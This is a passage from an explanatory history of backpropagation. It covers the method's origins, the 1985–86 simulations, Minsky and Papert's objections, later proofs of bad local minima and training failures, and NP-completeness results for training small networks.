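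*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the optimization researcher Philip Wolfe, who described a common misconception in 1982: that computing a function of n variables together with its gradient takes about n times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe wrote that, with care, the ratio is usually about 1.5.

The proof needs units with a well-defined slope. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and so has a kink at zero. Backpropagation still returns a number at a kink, but that number may not be a valid slope for the function. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of |t| − |t|, which is always 0. At t = 0, a program that handles the two copies of |t| separately could use a slope of 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and return 2 instead of 0.

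Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, but the simulations by Rumelhart and colleagues only approximated gradient descent. They pointed out that true descent takes infinitely small steps and uses the sum of the slopes over all the examples. In many of their simulations, they changed the weights after every example, which they considered close enough if the learning rate η was small. They also usually added momentum, so that each change included about 0.9 of the previous one. Momentum lets training move faster along a long narrow valley in the error surface without bouncing between its sides. They reported reaching the same solutions without it, but more slowly.

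### Who found it first

Several people had worked out the backward pass before 1985, some of them for purposes unrelated to neural networks. Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) traces the general idea of reducing a multistage system's error by gradient descent to control theory in the early 1960s. The Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa told Griewank that he thought of the backward pass in 1970, and he used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Griewank also credits a group working on chemical engineering models with finding it about five years earlier.

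Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, developed the method for multilayer networks around 1971. In an essay on the history, Liu quotes Werbos's account of his thesis committee, which doubted the idea and told him, "You've got to prove some theorems first." Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. Liu thinks Werbos has the best claim to have originated the method.

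Rumelhart rediscovered the method in 1982. Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician, had published a related method in the late 1960s. When asked about him later, Rumelhart accepted that Amari had the method but "didn't do anything with it". The 1985 report credits David Parker with an independent derivation and Yann Le Cun with a roughly similar scheme. Parker (1985) called the method Learning-Logic and expected it to lead directly to computers "which require no programming at all". When Schmidhuber criticised the award of the 2019 Honda Prize to Hinton, Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020).

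All of this concerns claim 2, that the training method computes the gradient correctly. When Rumelhart explained the method in 1982, Hinton's initial objections were about what happens after the gradient is computed. He replied that the method could not break symmetry and would get stuck in local minima.

### Why equal starting weights never work

If all the hidden units start with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they give the same output for every input. Their error signals are also the same, because δⱼ depends only on hⱼ, vⱼ and δ. Their weights therefore change by the same amounts and are still equal after the step. By the same argument, they stay equal after every later step.

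A network trained from equal weights can do no more than a network with one hidden unit, however many hidden units it has. Without direct connections from input to output, a network with one hidden unit cannot compute XOR, just as a single unit cannot, because its output can only rise or only fall as a weighted sum of the inputs increases. Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR with the right weights, but training from equal weights never reaches them. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient summed over the four examples is exactly zero, so the weights never change.

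Rosenblatt had proved a similar result for threshold units in 1962. His example has two hidden units and two output units, and the task is to turn on the first output for one of two stimuli and the second output for the other. Rosenblatt showed that if all the weights start equal, no rule is guaranteed to solve this task if it uses only information available at each unit and always treats identical units identically. Backpropagation is a rule of this kind. Hinton had Rosenblatt's argument in mind in 1982.

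To remedy this, Rosenblatt put randomness into the rule itself, and in the accompanying simulations all the weights into the hidden units started equal. Rumelhart and colleagues instead started from small random weights. They described equal weights as "a kind of local maximum" to which the system never returns once it escapes. This isn't strictly accurate, because training from equal weights can still lower the error, though not far enough.

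Random weights are almost never exactly equal, but the problem still limits what a theorem could promise. Unlike the perceptron theorem, a theorem about this rule cannot hold from every starting point. It would have to exclude some starting points, or hold only with a certain probability over the random choice. Guaranteeing a solution within a fixed number of steps is harder still, because the weights after each step depend smoothly on the weights before it. Two hidden units that start close enough to equal will still be nearly equal after that many steps. A random start therefore always has some chance, perhaps tiny, of not solving XOR in the time allowed.

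### Simulations on tasks that need hidden units

Hinton's objection about local minima had no such simple answer, so Rumelhart and colleagues relied on experiments. They usually used target outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, because a logistic unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.

They studied XOR most, using networks with two hidden units and networks with one hidden unit plus direct connections from the inputs to the output. In the run they described in detail, a network with one hidden unit solved the task after 558 sweeps through the four examples, with η = 0.5. The final weights were −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output, with biases of 2.2 on the hidden unit and 6.3 on the output. The hidden unit is on only when both inputs are off, and it then turns the output off. These weights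 give outputs of about 0.10, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.11, close to the targets.

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had trained XOR networks "hundreds of times", with only two failures. Both were in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections, and both times the network was right on two cases and gave 0.5 on the other two. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern with η = 0.25, further training made the weights larger but did not improve the answers. They called this a local minimum, a description that later work examined closely. With η of 0.5 or more, training escaped from it.

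Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, measured how long networks took to learn XOR, stopping training when the error was 0.01 per pattern. With η = 0.25, the average was about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. For m hidden units, up to about 40, the average was roughly 280 − 33 log₂ m. With eight hidden units, raising η from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to about 68, and larger values made training unstable. This was the most systematic experiment in the report, but it didn't measure how often training failed.

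Parity was the task on which Minsky and Papert had proved their strongest limits. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on it with two to eight inputs. In the one run for which they gave figures, a network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns. The network used nearly the same counting scheme as the Gamba perceptron, except that the number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of zeros in the input. Rumelhart and colleagues said they had not known of this solution before seeing it.

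They were also surprised that two hidden units were always enough for the symmetry task, which is to decide whether a string of bits reads the same in both directions. For six bits, one network took 1,208 presentations of each pattern. In each hidden unit, the weights for mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetric string added up to zero and the unit's negative constant weight kept it off. Within each half of the string, the weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible patterns gave a different sum and only its mirror image could cancel it. The two hidden units had opposite input weights, so any asymmetric string turned one of them on.

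The hidden units did not always find the code that people expected. In one task, the network had to copy a pattern with one of eight inputs on, through only three hidden units. The obvious solution is to give each pattern its own three-bit binary code, but the solution in the 1985 report uses hidden-unit outputs of 0.5 as well as 0 and 1. Hinton recalled that when he ran this task as a first test, he thought the hidden weights looked wrong and decided that backpropagation was "not that good after all", before noticing that the error was zero.

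### The task that often failed

Adding two two-bit numbers was the only task on which the simulations regularly failed. The smallest network for it has four inputs, three outputs and two hidden units, one of which feeds into the other. In a working solution, each hidden unit computes a carry. The unit that computes the first carry must pass its result to the other, because the second carry depends on the first.

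The network tends to learn the lowest bit of the sum before the middle one. The lowest bit is the XOR of the two low-order inputs, so computing it requires a hidden unit, and about half the time the network uses the wrong one. The remaining hidden unit then has no connection from the unit that detects the first carry. The network gets fifteen of the sixteen sums right but gives 3 + 3 = 4. Training can't fix this, because the change needed to correct one sum would first make others worse.

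Rumelhart and colleagues found that the system always solved the problem with one extra hidden unit. They expected that larger numbers might need two or three extra units. One run with three hidden units took 3,020 presentations of each pattern.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams turned this into a general explanation in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986). They wrote that they had met poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and that extra connections create extra dimensions, which "provide paths around the barriers". The addition experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show what the error surface looks like, and the paper has no proof. The idea became important much later, in the theory of very wide networks.

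### T and C, sequences and family trees

The T–C task was closer to vision. The network had to tell a block letter T from a block C at any position and in any of four rotations. Each letter has five squares, and Minsky and Papert had shown that no set of tests on pairs of points can separate them, so the task has order 3. Each hidden unit received input from a 3 × 3 patch. Rumelhart and colleagues forced all the hidden units to have the same weights, so that whatever the network learned at one position applied at every other.

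Training took between about 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns, and different runs ended with different detectors. Some responded to the protruding end of the T. The most common type turned off whenever any part of a letter entered its patch. A T turns off 21 of these units and the more compact C only 20, and the output unit can distinguish the letters by this difference of one. The network learned these detectors, but Rumelhart and colleagues had built in the fact that position doesn't matter, an example of the "significant prior structure" that Minsky and Papert thought learning would need.

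In all the tasks so far, the training examples included every possible input, or every input that differed in a way that mattered. The network could do well by storing the answers, and no new inputs were left to test it on. The 1985 report also includes a small experiment with held-out examples. It uses 25 sequences, each starting with two letters from A to E and continuing with four digits that the letters determine. The network had 30 hidden units connected to one another, which let it carry information from one time step to the next. After 260 sweeps through 20 of the sequences, it completed four of the other five correctly. On the fifth, one output that should have been above 0.5 and another that should have been below it were both 0.48. A second run, started from different random weights, completed all five correctly.

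In a harder version, the letters could arrive at varying times. The network had 60 hidden units and needed thousands of sweeps through 136 training examples. It completed most of the 14 test sequences perfectly, though Rumelhart and colleagues didn't give the exact number.

The *Nature* paper adds another test of this kind, on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network learned facts of the form "Colin has aunt" and had to name the person or people who completed them. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, it was right on the other four. The features its hidden units learned may help explain why. One unit mostly separated English people from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. None of these features is explicit in the input, which gives each person a separate unit. The result is good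 evidence that hidden units can learn useful features, but four held-out facts are a very small test.

### How much the experiments can support

The experiments show that this training method can solve tasks that no single unit can solve, and that it often does. They are much weaker evidence about how often it fails. Two failures in "hundreds" of XOR runs suggest a failure rate of around one per cent or less, but both occurred in one type of network, and Rumelhart and colleagues didn't report how many runs used it. They wrote that they did not know how often such local minima occur. They gave no run counts for parity, symmetry or T–C, and no figures for tic-tac-toe, character recognition or binary multiplication, which they also listed as successes.

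The tasks were also tiny. XOR has four possible inputs, addition has sixteen, six-bit symmetry has 64, and the largest parity task has 256. In the 1985 report the learning rate varied from 0.02 to 0.5 between tasks, and the stated policy was to make it as large as possible without causing oscillation, which has to be found by trial and error. Rumelhart and colleagues also chose the connections and the number of hidden units for each task. This is normal for a first demonstration, but it means the success rates depend on both the method and the choices of people who knew the answers and could adjust the settings.

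The experiments also did not measure how training time grows with the size of the task, the test that Minsky and Papert had proposed in 1969. The XOR run that the report describes in detail took 2,232 presentations, and the four-bit parity run took 45,200, about twenty times as many. These were single runs on different kinds of network, so the ratio is not a growth rate, but it gives some reason to measure one. The report gives no training times for parity with five to eight inputs.

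Terrence Sejnowski provided some independent evidence that backpropagation worked. He had developed a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, with Hinton, and he tried backpropagation after seeing it in 1983. Liu quotes his recollection that it was about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine and, given longer, more accurate. Sejnowski later used it to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text. Like the earlier simulations, NETtalk tested whether the method worked, this time at a larger scale, but did not establish conditions under which it is guaranteed to work.

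### "Virtually every case"

Rumelhart and colleagues ended the 1985 report by quoting Minsky and Papert's passage on multilayer machines. They conceded that their results "do not guarantee that we can find a solution for all solvable problems", but said that, as a practical matter, error propagation "leads to solutions in virtually every case". They believed they had answered the challenge and found "a learning result" powerful enough to show that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced.

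The simulations were strong evidence against the judgement that multilayer networks were sterile, but the "learning result" they supported was not the theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. The empirical claim also needs qualifying, since the smallest network for adding two-bit numbers failed about half the time. The *Nature* paper is more careful. It acknowledges that gradient descent "is not guaranteed to find a global minimum" and claims only that networks very rarely get stuck in minima much worse than the best.

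Of the six claims a learning theorem might make, the papers proved only claim 2, that the method computes the gradient correctly. For claim 1, that good weights exist, they relied on Minsky and Papert's observation that a large enough hidden layer can always recode the inputs suitably, and on the solutions that training found. The general theorems for claim 1 came in 1989.

The papers gave no argument for claim 3, that descent settles at a stationary point. In the two failed XOR runs, the weights were still growing when training ended. The papers had only simulations to support claim 4, that the end point is a global minimum, and claim 5, that descent gets there in a feasible time.

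The evidence on claim 6, that the trained network is right on new inputs, consisted of the sequence tests and the four family facts. Rumelhart and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from it. They noted that on small problems the system sometimes found solutions that "do not properly generalize", and said that early results on larger problems were encouraging but not yet ready to report.

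## Objections of 1988 and examples where gradient descent fails

Minsky and Papert replied to the claims of 1985 when they reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988. Liu notes that they kept the text of the 1972 printing and added a prologue and an epilogue. In the epilogue, which Olazaran quotes at length, they discussed backpropagation.

### What Minsky and Papert objected to

Minsky and Papert wrote that backpropagation is "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". They thought that many connectionists, who were then reviving neural networks, had mistaken it for a learning scheme that escapes the limits of hill-climbing. Hill-climbing takes small steps in whichever direction improves the result, and gradient descent does the same to reduce an error. They recalled that in the early years of cybernetics everybody understood that hill-climbing handles easy problems but almost always becomes impractical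 on larger ones. They were right about how little the 1985 derivation proves, but they based their expectation about larger problems on experience with earlier machines, not on a theorem.

They also wrote that "virtually nothing has been proved" about the problems on which the method works both efficiently and dependably. The method can fail to find a solution that exists, so in that narrow sense it is less powerful than the perceptron rule. They called the claim of success in "virtually every case" technically wrong and feared that it would discourage people from studying the failures. They wanted to know which learning procedures suit which tasks and what the error surface looks like for each kind of problem.

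The four-input parity run of 1985 took 45,200 presentations. Minsky and Papert wrote that nobody could tell whether this was a good or bad result without knowing why the procedure needed so many. Papert raised the same question about the 2,232 presentations for XOR in his 1988 essay on the Daily Papert site. He feared that connectionist theory was built on "quicksand", because all the demonstrations were toy-sized and no analysis showed that performance would hold up on realistic problems. He added that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970.

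Papert also thought that distributed networks have more difficulty learning several things at once than learning each alone. XOR, for example, requires an output of 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each case is easier to learn alone. *Perceptrons* contains a theorem about the difficulty of combining tasks, which Liu explains. Divide the retina into three equal parts, A, B and C. Deciding whether A has more points on than C is a task of order 1, and so is deciding whether B has more than C. But no fixed order is enough to decide whether both are true for retinas of every size. This theorem applies only if the hidden units are fixed and each is connected to a limited number of points. If hidden units can be connected to every point, two of them can make one comparison each and a third unit can combine the results.

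Minsky and Papert also went too far in the epilogue when they wrote that multilayer networks "will be no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons". A network with enough layers can do it. Its first layer has a unit for every pair of squares, which fires if both are on and they are neighbours or the same square. Two more layers find all pairs joined by a path of up to two steps, and each further pair of layers doubles that length. Seven doublings are enough for a 10 × 10 retina, and the number of units grows only a little faster than d³. This construction shows that good weights exist (claim 1), but gives no reason to expect that training would find them.

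Minsky was a little more generous when Olazaran interviewed him. He said that learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that by the time of the interview a million was "not so bad". He still thought nobody knew whether the new networks could solve any difficult problems.

### How training time grows

Connectionists had already begun to study scaling. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation* (1987), Plaut and Hinton wrote that the method's main drawback was how learning time grows with the size of the task and the network. They trained networks to associate 20 pairs of random ten-bit patterns, with 20 runs for each network. Training took an average of 212 sweeps through the pairs with 10 hidden units and 531 with 100.

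They traced the slowdown to the learning rate. An output unit with 100 incoming connections has ten times as many weights changing at once as a unit with 10, so its total input changes about ten times as much and overshoots. They divided the learning rate for each connection by the number of connections entering the same unit. With this change, extra hidden units made learning faster, and the larger network needed only 121 sweeps.

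Adding hidden layers slowed learning. Networks with one, two and four hidden layers took 100, 160 and 373 sweeps to learn 10 pairs of patterns. Plaut and Hinton also kept the task the same size throughout, while Minsky and Papert were worried about larger tasks.

In *Scaling relationships in back-propagation learning* (1988), Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs, searching for the best learning rate, momentum and starting weights for each size. Even with these settings, training time grew roughly as 4^d, where d is the number of inputs. It increased about 4,000-fold from two inputs to eight, while the number of possible input patterns increased only 64-fold. For parity, Minsky and Papert were right that training becomes impractical as the problem grows, but parity is unusually hard because changing any single input changes the answer.

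Connectionists could also point to tasks closer to practical use. Plaut and Hinton trained a network with 54 inputs and 24 hidden units to tell whether a noisy artificial sound pattern rose in pitch at the start. When they reused the same 1,000 examples, the network learned the noise in them and did poorly on new ones. It reached 97.8% accuracy, which they thought was close to the best possible, when they generated fresh examples throughout training, 250,000 in all. According to Olazaran, NETtalk learned to pronounce its training text with 95% accuracy and a continuation from the same speaker with 78%.

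DARPA, the US defence research agency, decided to fund neural networks in the hope that large ones would do well on large problems. Olazaran quotes its deputy director of research as admitting that "the theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement".

### Independent tests

Anderson's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), compared backpropagation with other ways of training hidden units on a multiplexer with six inputs. Two of the inputs are an address that selects one of the other four, and the network must output the value of the selected input. A single unit gets at most 40 of the 64 possible input patterns right. Anderson's network had four hidden units and direct connections from the inputs to the output.

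Each method had 300,000 presentations, and Anderson averaged the results over 30 runs. The table gives the number of mistakes made during training and the number of wrong answers among the 64 inputs afterward.

| Method | Wrong at the end (of 64) | Mistakes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.0 | 1,962 |
| Reinforcement learning, fewest mistakes | 0.08 | 7,411 |
| Deterministic hill-climbing without gradients | 14.2 | 94,977 |
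| Random search around the best weights so far | 13.1 | 103,866 |
| Rosenblatt's 1962 procedure | 23.9 | 121,115 |

Backpropagation solved the task every time. Rosenblatt's procedure did no better than a single unit, although Anderson pointed out that a fair test would need to try more settings for it.

This is better evidence of reliability than the 1985 report gave, because Anderson stated the number of runs and set the same task for every method. Anderson also noted that the comparison covered only one task and one network, and that the experimenter had "become part of every learning algorithm" by trying settings and keeping the best. In shorter runs of backpropagation without momentum, learning rates from 0.25 to 4 left fewer than one wrong answer, while a rate of 0.05 left about 20 and a rate of 16 left about 18.

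Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, returned to the XOR network with two hidden units and no direct connections. They drew the starting weights at random between −ρ and ρ and varied ρ from 0.1 to 10, with two learning rates and three levels of momentum. A run failed if the network did not put all four answers on the correct side of 0.5 after 50,000 sweeps. Failures were rare when ρ was 0.5 or less, but between ρ = 2 and ρ = 4 the failure rate ranged from 5% to 50%. They concluded that the 1986 claim of rare failure came from focusing on a narrow range of starting weights, which they called the "eye of the storm".

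Kolen and Pollack also mapped the results of training from 40,000 starting points on a grid, varying two weights and keeping the rest fixed. The boundaries between starts that succeeded quickly and starts that did not were intricate and looked like fractals. Even on OR, which a single unit can learn, two almost identical starts could end in quite different networks. Most of these maps used large learning rates, around 3, so part of the intricacy may come from the step size rather than the error surface. Kolen and Pollack took no position on what happens as the step size approaches zero.

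### Was the XOR failure a local minimum?

James McClelland and Rumelhart remarked in 1988 that one could almost write a book about solving XOR, and Bland's *Learning XOR* (1998) opens with that remark. Some of the work on XOR concerned the two failed runs of 1985, which Rumelhart and colleagues had attributed to a local minimum.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1996), in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Quadratic Minima*, analysed the simpler of the two XOR networks from 1985, which has one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs. They proved that every minimum of its error surface has zero error and every other stationary point is a saddle. Zero error is possible only with targets strictly between 0 and 1, such as the 0.1 and 0.9 used in 1985.

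They concluded that training reaches a correct solution with probability one, because the saddle points take up no volume in the space of weights. That would be a learning theorem for one network and one task, but it doesn't follow from the shape of the surface alone. Many starting points might lead to the same saddle, and the weights might grow forever without approaching any stationary point.

The failed runs used the other network, which has two hidden units and no direct connections. Hamey (1998) proved in *XOR has no local minima* that this network's error surface has no local minima either, so the 1985 runs did not get stuck at local minima in the strict sense. Training this network can still get stuck, as an example with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 shows.

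Suppose the first hidden unit has weights of −8 from the first input, 5 from the second and −2.5 from the constant input, and the second hidden unit has −8, −5 and 2.5. Their weights to the output are 2.59 and −2.59. When the first input is 0, the network outputs the required 0.1 and 0.9. When the first input is 1, both hidden units are almost off, so the outputs are 0.497 where the target is 0.9 and 0.503 where it is 0.1. The total squared error is 0.324.

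Both hidden units raise the output when the second input changes from 0 to 1, which is right when the first input is 0 and wrong when it is 1. Gradient descent reduces the error by making the two weights of −8 more negative, which switches the hidden units off more completely when the first input is 1. The two outputs approach 0.5, and the error approaches 0.32 but never falls below it. The units' slopes shrink as they switch off, so each step is smaller than the last.

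The error has no local minimum at finite weights, because some small change to the weights always lowers it. From every finite point, a path leads steadily downhill to zero error, but steepest descent need not follow it. This fits the 1985 description of the failed runs, in which the weights kept growing but the answers did not improve. Proving that an error surface has no bad local minima therefore does not prove that gradient descent will succeed.

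An extra hidden unit does not remove every local minimum with non-zero error. *A Local Minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR Network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) described a region of such minima in a network with three hidden units. This refuted a result previously accepted as proved, that n − 1 hidden units rule out such minima for n examples. The original proof had relied on an unusual definition of a local minimum.

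Other researchers counted stationary points numerically. Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, found that saddle points vastly outnumber local minima. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the numbers of minima and saddles both grow rapidly with the size of the network. This doesn't contradict Hamey, because Mehta and colleagues added a penalty for large weights to the error. The penalty stops the weights from growing forever, and can create a minimum where the error would otherwise keep falling as the weights grow.

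### Failures with no hidden units

Martin Brady, Raghu Raghavan and Joseph Slawny showed in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (1989) that backpropagation can fail on data that the perceptron rule separates. The failure comes from the squared error, which penalises an output for being too far on the right side as well as for being on the wrong side.

Even a linear unit with one input shows the effect. Take four examples at x = −1, 0, 1 and 8, with labels −1, −1, +1 and +1. The output 2x − 1 has the right sign on all of them, so the perceptron rule finds a solution. But that output is 15 at x = 8, where the target is 1, and its total squared error is 200. The lowest possible error is 2, for the output 0.2x − 0.4, which has the wrong sign at x = 1, where it equals −0.2. Gradient descent with a sensible learning rate always reaches the lowest error of a linear unit,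 so it misclassifies the example at x = 1.

A logistic output unit limits the penalty, since its output cannot exceed 1, but some penalty remains when the targets are 0.1 and 0.9. Take 100 examples at x = 0 with target 0.1, 100 at x = 8 with target 0.9, and one at x = 1 with target 0.9. Some weights hit the first 200 targets exactly and give the last example an output of 0.16, for a total error of 0.55. Weights that put every example on the correct side of 0.5 must either make the unit's total rise so steeply that the output at x = 8 is nearly 1, or leave the output at x = 0 well above 0.1. Either way, the first 200 examples add about 1 or more to the error. The weights with the lowest error therefore misclassify an example.

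Brady and colleagues gave examples of separable data for which the error has a single minimum that fails to separate the classes, so gradient descent is certain to fail. In another example, with only four input vectors, a bad local minimum attracts descent from a large region of starting weights, so failure is likely but not certain. They also showed that networks with hidden layers can fail on such data.

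In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima Even for Networks Without Hidden Layers* (1989), Eduardo Sontag and Héctor Sussmann gave an example with only binary inputs. It has 125 training examples, four weights and a threshold. They proved that a bad local minimum exists, but not that gradient descent from ordinary starting weights ends there.

They also published a remedy in *Back Propagation Separates Where Perceptrons Do* (1991), which is to count an output beyond its target as having no error. In the four-example case above, the output 2x − 1 would then have zero error. With this change, a single logistic unit has no bad local minima on separable data, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps separates the classes in finite time from any starting weights. This result is a counterpart of the perceptron theorem for gradient descent, but it covers only networks with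 no hidden units.

Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed how numerous bad minima can be in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996). Suppose each weight of a logistic unit has its own group of examples, in which all the other inputs are zero. The total error is then a sum of separate curves, one for each weight. If each curve has two dips, every combination of dips is a local minimum, so 20 weights give 2²⁰, or more than a million. This result also shows only that such training sets exist. The minima arise because the logistic unit is paired with squared error, and with a suitable error measure the surface for a single unit is convex.

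Bad minima of this kind also need targets that the unit cannot match exactly. If some weights u produce every target, moving the weights straight towards u brings every output closer to its target, so the error falls until the weights reach u. The perceptron proof uses u in much the same way, and neither argument works for networks with hidden units.

### Bad minima with hidden units

In *On the Problem of Local Minima in Backpropagation* (1992), Marco Gori and Alberto Tesi looked for conditions that exclude bad minima. They proved that, for suitable multilayer architectures, backpropagation converges to a solution if the classes are linearly separable. The result therefore covers only tasks that a single unit could solve.

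Without separability, gradient descent can fail even on a small task. vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, a page of demonstrations for a training program, reproduces an example by Monica Bianchini and Gori that adds a fifth point to XOR. The XOR inputs are 0 or 1, and the new point is the centre, (0.5, 0.5), with target 0. Two hidden units can still solve the task by responding to the difference between the inputs, which is 0 at all three points with target 0.

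But XOR also has a solution that depends on the sum of the inputs, with a high output when the sum is near 1 and a low output when it is 0 or 2. The centre and the two corners with target 1 all have a sum of 1, so they all get the same output. The error is lowest when that output is 2/3, which gives a total squared error of 2/3. The output forms a ridge over these three points. A small change that tilts the ridge leaves the two corners on opposite sides of it, so their outputs fall when they should rise. To solve the task, the network would have to lose most of what it had learned. The example shows that a bad solution exists and why small steps don't leave it, but not how often training reaches it.

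Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie proved a much more general result in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2019). Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units have infinitely many bad local minima for almost all practical data sets. XOR, with −1 for false and +1 for true, illustrates the idea. Two ReLU hidden units can compute it, because 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is right in all four cases.

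Now suppose the two hidden totals are x₁ + 3 and x₂ + 3, and the weights to the output, including the constant one, are zero. Both totals are at least 2 for every input, so both units are on, and they stay on after any small change to the weights. While both are on, the network acts as a single linear unit, whose lowest error on XOR is 4. The network outputs 0 everywhere, so its error is already 4, and no small change to the weights can lower it. Gradient descent with small steps gets stuck at an error of 4 if it starts close enough to these weights. But the usual starting weights leave many units off for some of the inputs, and the theorem doesn't show how often training gets stuck this way.

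*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir, 2018) studies networks that add up the outputs of m ReLU units. The inputs are random, and the targets come from another network of the same form, so a perfect solution always exists. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima exist when m is between 6 and 20. In its experiments, gradient descent from random starting weights often ended in one, and more often in larger networks. This happened much less often when the trained network had slightly more units than the one that produced the targets. That result is in line with what Rumelhart and colleagues had suggested about extra connections in 1986.

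Adding hidden units does not always make training succeed. Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion, in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), gave a simple data set that networks with one hidden ReLU layer and very small starting weights fail to fit, even with many more units than they need. Early in training, the hidden units turn towards a few directions, and on this data set those directions leave the network unable to fit all the examples. The proof follows the path of descent and shows that it ends at a stationary point with an error above the global minimum.

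The endless slope of the XOR example has also turned up in newer networks. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), by Flavio Martinelli and colleagues, describes channels along which the error falls extremely slowly as the incoming weights of two hidden units become equal and their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Gradient descent and related methods often entered these channels on a range of tasks with numerical targets, and the end of a run looked like a flat local minimum unless it was inspected closely.

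## Proofs that no efficient method can train every network

The failures described so far are specific to backpropagation on particular data, and a better training method might avoid them. In 1987 computer scientists began to find limits that apply to every method, the kind of "profound reason for the failure" that Minsky and Papert had imagined. The most general limits rest on assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. Most experts accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

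### Training as an NP-complete problem

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if anyone who has a solution can check it efficiently. For example, it may be hard to find a route through 50 cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, but it is easy to add up the length of a proposed route.

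An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem in NP is NP-complete with a reduction, a recipe that rewrites every case of a known NP-complete problem as a case of the new one.

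In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has any weights that make it right on every example in a given training set. The problem remains NP-complete if the network has to be right on only two-thirds of the examples, and Judd's result covers many kinds of unit, including smooth ones. But *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) pointed out that Judd's networks had irregular connections and a number of hidden units that grew with the number of inputs, which left open the possibility that only such networks were hard to train.

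### Three units are enough

Blum and Rivest proved that the problem is already NP-complete for the kind of network that computes XOR, with two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit, when only the number of inputs d grows. But for a single threshold unit, each example gives one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming, a standard method for such systems, solves them in polynomial time.

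The reduction starts from set splitting, a puzzle in which we must divide some items between two sides so that none of the given groups of items lies entirely on one side. With items 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put item 2 on one side and items 1 and 3 on the other. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete in general.

The reduction turns the puzzle into training examples with one input, 0 or 1, for each item:

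- The input with only zeros has label +1.
- Each input with a single 1, which stands for one item, has label −1.
- Each input with 1s for exactly the members of one group has label +1.

In the example, 000, 110 and 011 have label +1, while 100, 010 and 001 have label −1.

Suppose for now that the output unit computes AND, so that the network answers +1 only when both hidden units are on. Then both units must be on for every input labelled +1, and at least one must be off for every input that represents a single item.

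A solution to the puzzle gives suitable weights. Each hidden unit corresponds to one side. It has weight −1 for the items on that side and weight d for the others, and it is on when its total is above −½. In the example, the unit for item 2 has weights (3, −1, 3). Its total is −1 for 010, so it is off, and 2 for each group, so it is on. The unit for items 1 and 3 has weights (−1, 3, −1). It is off for 100 and 001 and on for both groups. This works in general because every group contains at least one item from the other side, and that item's weight of d outweighs all the −1s.

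Suitable weights also give a solution to the puzzle. Each item goes on the side of a hidden unit that is off for it. No group can then be entirely on one side. If one were, that side's unit would be on for the input 000 and off for each member of the group alone. Each member's weight would therefore be negative enough to turn the unit off by itself, so the unit would also be off when all the members were present, but it has to be on for the group.

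The output unit might compute something other than AND, so Blum and Rivest added three more inputs and six more examples. No single unit can separate the +1 examples among these six from the others. Two hidden units can do so only if the output unit gives +1 for exactly one combination of their outputs, which reduces the problem to the AND case.

An efficient training method that always succeeded when suitable weights exist would therefore solve set splitting. We could convert the puzzle into training examples, run the method for its guaranteed time and check the weights. If they fit the examples, the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise it has none. So unless P = NP, the perceptron theorem has no counterpart for this network that guarantees finding suitable weights in polynomial time whenever they exist, whether the method is backpropagation or any other.

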